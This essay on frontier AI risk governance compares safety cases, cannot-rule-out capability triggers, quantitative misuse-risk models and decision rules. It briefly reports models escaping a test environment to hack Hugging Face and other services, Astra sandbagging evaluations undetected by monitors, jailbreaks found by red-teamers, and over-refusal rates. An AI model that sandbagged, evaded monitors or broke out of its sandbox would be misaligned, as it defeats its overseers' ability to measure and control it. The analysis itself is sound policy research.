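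An argument has advantages over a list. A company can install every item on a list and still be vulnerable to an attack that the list's author did not foresee, but to make a good argument it has to address that attack. The developer can also replace an obsolete control without amending the policy. And the required evidence can increase gradually with the danger, which avoids the abrupt steps that building codes have at the boundaries between classes. For the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic at first accepts a fairly simple argument based mostly on what the model cannot do, and expects monitoring and other evidence as that argument becomes harder to maintain.

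This approach is less predictable. An outsider can more easily check whether a company has an inventory of its software than whether its argument is strong. If a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, one developer may consider that excellent, while another points out that a million attempts would produce a thousand successes. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments. For now, its own executives judge them in most cases. They do so when a finished model is waiting to be released, which is when a company has most to gain from finding an argument convincing.

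Building codes contain both prescriptive rules, which specify the construction, and performance-based rules, which specify the result and require the designer to prove that the design achieves it. The rule that "prequalified" the steel joint that cracked in the Northridge earthquake was prescriptive, and the requirement for laboratory tests that replaced it was a step towards performance-based rules.

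Anthropic made a second change at the same time, and it probably reduces predictability more than the first. The arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy lists Anthropic's own commitments in a separate column, and some of them are weaker. For new biological weapons, the industry recommendation would probably mean security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying ways such an attack could happen and advise policymakers on how to detect them. With a binding requirement for a strong argument, the public would have known roughly how safe a future model had to be, though not how Anthropic would achieve it. They can't learn that from a recommendation, but they can at least see the gap by comparing the two columns.

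OpenAI is also moving towards safety arguments, and wants them earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

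## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

When a model is near a capability threshold, tests often don't clearly show which side it is on, so the developer needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous, because they could not show that it was safe without them.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could keep its existing protections only if it showed that a model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold. If it could not, it promised to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule reverses the burden of proof, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

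A company that must add safeguards only after finding a dangerous capability can save money by not looking very hard. If it must add them unless it can rule the capability out, it has to pay for them even when its evidence is weak, so it has a reason to test more thoroughly. The incentive is imperfect, because a test can miss a capability the model has, and the company may then wrongly rule it out.

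In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test sets a task that any model above the danger threshold should be able to do. A model that fails is below the threshold, but one that succeeds may still be harmless, because an attacker would need to do more than that task. A rule-in test, meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, is harder to run and typically measures how much the model helps people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

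### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had partly made its decision before it tested Opus 4. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to launch its next most advanced model with ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wanted to have the protections ready early and start improving them.

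In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It considered up to 2.8 times acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the dangerous capability. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic released it with the ordinary protections.

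The caution was reasonable because the groups were too small to give a precise ratio. If the true average without the model were 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% with the model would mean an uplift of 3.15. But the trial could not have shown an uplift of 5, since a perfect score is only four times 25%. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

A rule for capabilities that cannot be ruled out still needs a boundary, and Anthropic set this one by judgement rather than by applying its numerical limits mechanically. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% was supposed to rule the capability out and a score above 80% to rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, too high to rule the capability out on either task, but Anthropic still concluded from all its evidence that the model was below the threshold. In the planning trial, the effective dividing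 line was between 1.70 and 2.53, lower than the stated limit of 2.8.

The safeguards broadly followed the plans described earlier. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model. Because a model is a very large file, the limit gives staff more time to notice a theft. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

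*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

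The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, nine successes are too few to rule out either a large benefit or a large hindrance.

These results suggest that the alarm over Opus 4 was false, or at least premature, but they don't prove it, because an attacker might be more persistent or experienced than a student volunteer. They also show that the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of test. Opus 4 multiplied scores on a written plan by 2.5, but models of the same period had a much smaller effect on what novices achieved in the laboratory. Anthropic had recognised that written plans were a weaker substitute for the real task.

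### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

Two months after the Opus 4 decision, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI defined a model's capability as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but OpenAI still treated it as High.

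The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than its predecessors. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the clearest improvement on tasks that required searching many sources. On ten questions chosen because the older o3 model usually failed them, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

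AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI explained that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several increases that each looked minor could together carry a model over it. Small increases do add up, but that doesn't explain why the line falls between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and any choice within such a series is somewhat arbitrary. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised ChatGPT Agent's High rating as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

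OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated checks to all its traffic. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model determined whether the user could see the answer. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions), and OpenAI patched them all.

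OpenAI also gave quizzes about anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, to people without a biology background. On abrin, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. These results are some evidence that the safeguards worked, but little evidence of how dangerous the model would be without them, because participants used a version with safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to that danger. It included OpenAI's models from the same summer, so it raises similar doubt about whether the High rating was necessary.

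### Astra, August and September 2026

Both 2025 decisions concerned biology, but the concern with Astra was hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

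The developer paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, for dangerous actions.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

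The cannot-rule-out rule was only part of the reason for this pause. In explaining the slowdown, OpenAI cited both the early evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws because Astra might have seen some of the earlier ones in training, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

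The August alarm was therefore correct, and OpenAI confirmed it in 25 days. The question about Opus 4 was still open when the laboratory trial appeared nine months later. Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because a working exploit is direct evidence of the dangerous ability and experts can try it on their own computers, whereas no developer can lawfully ask volunteers to make a pathogen.

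### What false and missed alarms cost

If an alarm is false, the developer has delayed or restricted a model for nothing. Several of these costs have published figures, although they measure different things:

| Safeguard | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers, research version | 23.7% more computing; 0.38% more harmless queries refused |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of harmless queries refused |
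| OpenAI's second biology check for ChatGPT Agent, on difficult test cases | 35% of what it flagged was acceptable; it missed 16% of what it should have flagged |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The newer system needs much less compute because a light check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the underlying paper, acknowledges that the earlier version's overhead had limited its practical use.

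Mistaken refusals can be rare overall but common for a few users. Suppose, with invented figures, that one harmless query in 200 concerns the kind of biology that the classifiers screen, and that all the mistaken refusals fall on those queries. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean a rate of 10% for those biology queries. OpenAI accepted some errors of this kind when it set its biology checks to catch as much as possible, even if they blocked safe uses. Specialists testing ChatGPT Agent flagged 25 cases in which it was too cautious about safe biology.

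OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of all the company's computing. If running those models took half of OpenAI's computing (an invented share), the monitoring would add 10% to the total. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no amounts.

In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also leave defenders without a useful tool. Defenders could gain from discoveries like the two unreported flaws that Astra found, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Yet at launch only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt tasks unrelated to security. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed because of these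 limits.

A missed alarm could do far more harm, but there is much less to measure. For biological weapons, the only figures are the severity definitions in the companies' own policies. In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face incident is the closest case to a missed alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical, and an unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes staff time and any losses at the companies the models hacked.

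A higher rating for Sol might not have prevented the incident. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. But the models were in a test environment, and OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to all such work. This gap in coverage was the main failure. A rule that requires safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out helps only if those safeguards apply where the harm can start.

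### When almost no model can be ruled out

The rule separates models only while some are clearly below the threshold, and fewer models now are. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it plans as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on its hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In biology, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same High rating as ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first model in the Instant series that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

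The trigger can become less informative as harmless models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in five is dangerous and that a rule-out test fails to clear 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A model that the test fails to clear then has a 70% chance of being dangerous. If harmless models improve until the test fails to clear 90% of them too, that chance falls to 21%, barely above the 20% before testing.

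A low score may also become weaker evidence that an ability is absent, because a model might be able to hide the ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the company's monitors detecting it. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

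A trigger that applies to every new model can be acceptable. If the safeguard adds 1% to computing costs and blocks one harmless query in 2,000, a developer can reasonably put it on all its most capable models instead of debating which of them need it. ASL-3 has moved in this direction, starting as a provisional measure for one model and becoming a standing commitment in Anthropic's current policy.

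Precaution is harder at higher thresholds, where safeguards are expensive or don't exist yet. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still did not fully define ASL-4. If the company had been unable to rule out that a model needed ASL-4 protections, the policy would have required safeguards that the company had not defined. The company would have had to change the policy or stop.

Anthropic did change the policy before it reached that point, replacing the fixed levels with safety arguments and risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

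Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research relies partly on observed results instead of capability tests. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. This avoids disputes over test scores, but the acceleration may already be under way when the company detects it.

For Astra, OpenAI looked for stronger evidence at the next higher threshold. This approach worked because experts could demonstrate the capability directly, but it would be much harder to repeat in biology.

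Both companies also distinguish between users. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers, and OpenAI planned a less restricted ChatGPT Agent for trusted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. These exceptions make a false alarm less harmful to the people most likely to be affected, and the company can grant them without deciding whether the model is truly above the threshold. However, the company has to choose which users to trust. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations with which it already has a relationship, so a new laboratory doing equally useful work may have to use the restricted model.

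## Attempts to estimate the probability of AI harm

A capability test can show that a model would help novices make a pathogen, but not how many people would try, how many would fail or how many the police would stop first. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to estimate those numbers. One aim is to give AI developers a limit on the risk itself, like the limits aviation and nuclear regulators already have.

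### What a risk threshold has to specify

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a possible AI risk threshold, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Before releasing the system, the developer would estimate the increase. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the developer would add safeguards and estimate again.

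For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. They would also let a risk estimate influence a release decision, but not settle it. For example, a company might have to inform its board or run deeper tests if the estimate exceeded the limit.

Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which harms to count together. American regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer with the same limit for each of twenty kinds of attack could meet every limit and still impose a total risk of up to twenty times that limit.

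Koessler and colleagues want limits on the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The measured increase also depends on the baseline. If each company measures it against a world that already contains its competitors' models, all of them can call their own contribution small.

AI developers could copy risk limits from other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Britain has two limits for nuclear risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit, which is a hundred times smaller, is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to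 one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from elsewhere instead of weighing costs against benefits. A developer that borrowed a limit would still need an estimate of its own risk to compare with it. The information for that estimate is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

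### How a quantitative risk model works

The most detailed published attempt concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

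expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs 500,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. If AI raises the number of attempts per group to 15 a year and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to 22.5 million dollars a year.

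Murray and colleagues first use crime statistics, case studies and a review by a specialist to set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then split the attack into stages, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chance of overall success is the product of the stage probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before.

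The team then linked each stage to a test of AI models. They used two collections of 40 hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. For each stage, an expert estimates how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model that can do a particular task and all easier ones. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One ransomware scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty can require 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

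Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both collections. The estimated loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but these decreases may be partly an artefact of how the team estimated AI's effect. Human experts supplied those estimates only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Its ranges were sometimes much narrower than the baseline ranges, which removed the extreme values and lowered the average.

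The scenario with human estimates shows how fragile the numbers are. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. One of them, apparently without noticing, gave a value a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase. The human experts expected a much larger rise in losses than the simulated experts did, in some places more than ten times larger. Their average estimate was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leave out any improvement in defences, so the results describe the danger before safeguards.

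### Estimates for engineered viruses and computer worms

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a simpler model to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It has six inputs: the number of people of each relevant type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would become epidemics, and the number of people an epidemic would kill.

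In the AI scenario, an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI can help produce attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards. Brackets show the range that Righetti thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
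| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] |
| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million [0.1–10 million] | 2.5 million [0.1–10 million] |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |

The results come from a simulation over the full ranges, so the last row is not the product of the two above it. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

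Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would become an epidemic. The central estimates therefore imply roughly one attack every 130 years without AI help and one every 20 years with it. No historical record is long enough to check the first figure, and the second depends on AI help that has not been available for even a few years. The reviewers' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they had read Righetti's analysis before giving their own estimates.

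Experiments can at least test whether a model meets the conditions. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues described earlier, novices with AI completed the core tasks about as often as those without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. If novices doing substitute tasks are a fair guide, the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the 10-point improvement, though newer models may reach it.

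Computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, have a better historical record. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used powerful exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Developing such exploits is the main obstacle for less skilled attackers.

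Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 people in each round of a survey to imagine that a freely available AI without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an exploit of this kind in three months. The median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled. In their risk model, expected damage from the first major worm rose by about $1–10 billion a year. Direct questions about total damage gave results of a similar order of magnitude. This check is useful but limited because the answers came from the same small survey.

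The median expert predicted that AI would reach this point in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are probably too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared after the survey, was much better at developing exploits than earlier models.

### Five uncertain stages

Uncertainty grows quickly when a model multiplies several guesses. For example, OpenAI tests for five stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to release. If somebody makes a serious attempt, and the best estimate of success at each stage is 20%, the chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100.

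Now suppose that each 20% could be wrong by a factor of three either way, so that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between about 7% and 60%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be wrong by a factor of

3^√(5 + 20ρ)

in either direction, where ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two stages. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the factor is about 12, because some stages turn out easier than expected and others harder. If the errors move together exactly, ρ is 1 and the factor is 3⁵, or 243. Halfway between, at 0.5, it is already about 70.

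| Errors at the five stages | Low end of the 90% range | High end | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 270 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Moving together | 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 13 | about 1 in 44 |

The last column matters most to a probability-weighted rule, which uses the average over all the possibilities. The calculation caps each stage probability at 100%. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the best estimates for each stage give 32 expected deaths per attempt. With the same best estimates, allowing for independent errors raises this to about 100, and allowing for correlated errors raises it to about 2,300.

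The errors are likely to be correlated. If experts overrate the importance of hands-on laboratory skill, they will underestimate a novice's chances at every stage that requires it. An expert who is pessimistic about AI will tend to give high figures throughout. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the values in each run of their simulation from the same expert, much as seismologists follow one complete path through a logic tree. This method cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

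Errors common to two estimates distort a comparison between them less than they distort the estimates themselves. If Righetti has overestimated how many people would attempt an attack, the estimates with and without AI are both too high, but their ratio may still be about right. Righetti's central figures imply that AI makes an epidemic about seven times as likely, and the reviewers' figures imply six times. Murray and colleagues similarly think their results are more useful for setting priorities than for measuring total losses. However, a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues recommend limits the absolute increase in risk, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

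Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough to decide whether a model needs safeguards if the whole range lies on one side of the limit. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help spans a factor of about 85, nearly as much as the gap between Britain's two nuclear limits. The central estimates imply that AI help adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance. That is 85 times the 0.01% a year that British regulators of dangerous goods transport consider unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The increase is still 13 times that limit if both estimates are at the bottom of their ranges, so by this standard a model that met Righetti's conditions would need safeguards even then.

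Safeguards would have to prevent about 99% of the added risk to bring the central increase down to 0.01%, and 99.99% to bring it down to one in a million, a level the same regulators consider acceptable. Testing can measure how often a filter blocks a set of dangerous questions, but it cannot establish that the filter would stop all but one in 10,000 determined attackers.

### What Europe asks for and what a developer reports

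The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for companies that offer the most advanced models in the European Union. The Code is a voluntary way to meet obligations in the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the Code agree to assess both the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They must also work out how each harm could occur and use the results to design their tests.

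Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they consider its systemic risks acceptable, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company may estimate these risks in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative terms. It still regards the requirement to estimate risk as an advance on simply comparing test results with capability thresholds. The requirement does make a company address likelihood openly, but two companies could both call a risk "low" while having very different probabilities in mind.

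Anthropic's risk reports give their overall ratings in words. Anthropic rated the risk of a model sabotaging an organisation that uses it as "Very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of harm from misaligned actions (those that conflict with what people intended) by Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In August 2026, the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

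A company that reports a rise in its own risk deserves some credit, but its ratings show only the direction of the change, not its size. One reader might imagine a move from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and another from 1% to 5%. They would disagree about how much extra protection the new rating justifies, and neither could use the rating to show that the other was wrong.

An outside reviewer can still examine the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Such a review can find a gap in the argument without establishing that the risk is higher, but it would be easier to judge how much the gap matters if the company had also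 given a range of probabilities.

### Whether numbers improve the decision

Numerical estimates allow comparisons between different dangers. Righetti's central estimate of the extra harm from AI-assisted virus attacks is about $100 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti's central estimate for worms is $1–10 billion a year. Taken at face value, these figures would justify spending at least ten times as much to remove the first risk as the second. Capability thresholds for the two risks could not be compared in this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a threshold should be quantitative, even with large uncertainty, so that people know when they are approaching it.

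Numerical estimates also help people find where they disagree. Respondents to the worm survey broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Researchers can investigate both questions. Righetti published a calculator that lets readers adjust the inputs and see how expected deaths change.

A limit chosen in advance can check motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but the same motives can then bias the probability estimate. In the five-stage example, an assessor who lowers each probability by 30%, from 20% to 14%, cuts the final estimate by 83%, though no single adjustment looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, some of them from outside the company. This would make deliberate underestimation harder, but no assessor would estimate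 every stage, so the simulation could no longer capture one expert's general optimism or pessimism.

Single figures can also suggest false precision, because readers tend to remember "1% a year" and forget "0.15 to 13%". One response is to use broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace so that assessors assign each risk a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. If each band covers a factor of ten, the range in the five-stage example spans about two bands if the errors are independent and nearly five if they move together. A range of five bands gives little information about likelihood, but it shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

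The average can also hide the outcomes people fear most. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for rare, extreme losses when they estimate a mean, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss. A seismic hazard curve similarly shows the probability of exceeding each level of shaking.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers already rely on probabilities without disclosing them. They examined five companies' frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none specified how much remaining risk the company would accept or how the company would estimate it. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but it does not represent the views of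 the whole institute.

Their main objection is that the frameworks treat foreseen dangers as if they were the only ones. They want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests miss one and the chance that its safeguards fail. Their clearest example is an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, but the company could not make that case for a danger it did not understand well.

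A simple calculation supports the criticism that companies are making confident judgments about risk without stating them. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model is worth 10 billion dollars and a catastrophe would cost 10 trillion. A company that weighs the two and releases the model is treating the added chance of catastrophe as less than one in 1,000, whether or not it writes the number down. Anthropic now has to make this comparison in its risk reports, which partly answers the criticism, but outsiders cannot tell from the word "low" whether the company means less than one in 1,000.

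Collman and colleagues believe that an honest estimate would show that continued development is unacceptably risky. That conclusion depends on their view that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, and the absence of estimates does not prove that view. There is also no good method yet for producing the total they ask for. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would require a different approach from theirs, and Righetti's model covers only one route to biological harm. Any estimate a developer published for everything else would be a guess about dangers that nobody has described.

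## When a consequence trigger decides better, and when it does worse

A poor estimate of probability can be good enough for a decision if its whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, as it did in Memphis for a code that added 10% to construction costs. A consequence trigger is more useful when the estimates fall on both sides of that point, or when the people making them have an incentive to get them wrong.

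### The break-even probability

Suppose that a disaster with probability p would cause a loss L. A safeguard costs C and has effectiveness e, the chance that it stops a disaster that would otherwise happen. Its expected benefit is p × e × L. Setting this equal to the cost gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (eL)

If the safeguard costs $1 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss, p* is $1 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.2%. For a loss ten times as large, p* is 0.02%.

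The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of analysis to regulators who can set a range for an unknown quantity but don't know where in that range it falls. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it.

Suppose that estimates of p for the $1 trillion disaster run from 0.001% to 5%. The safeguard's expected benefit is then $5 million at the bottom of the range, far less than it costs, and $25 billion at the top. Using expected value to decide therefore requires a judgement about how much weight each estimate deserves. Someone who gives the 5% estimate a weight of one in ten, and the 0.001% estimate the rest, gets an average of 0.5% and should buy the safeguard. With a weight of one in a hundred, the average is 0.05% and the safeguard is too expensive.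 The safeguard is worth buying if the 5% estimate gets a weight above about 4%.

### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule needs no weights. Regret is how much worse the result of a choice is than the result of the best choice given the true probability. The developer works out the largest regret each option could bring, then picks the option with the smaller one.

| True probability | Net benefit of the safeguard | Regret from buying it | Regret from not buying it |
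|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −$0.995 billion | $0.995 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $24 billion | 0 | $24 billion |

Buying the safeguard wastes at most about $1 billion, while going without it can cost $24 billion, so the developer buys it.

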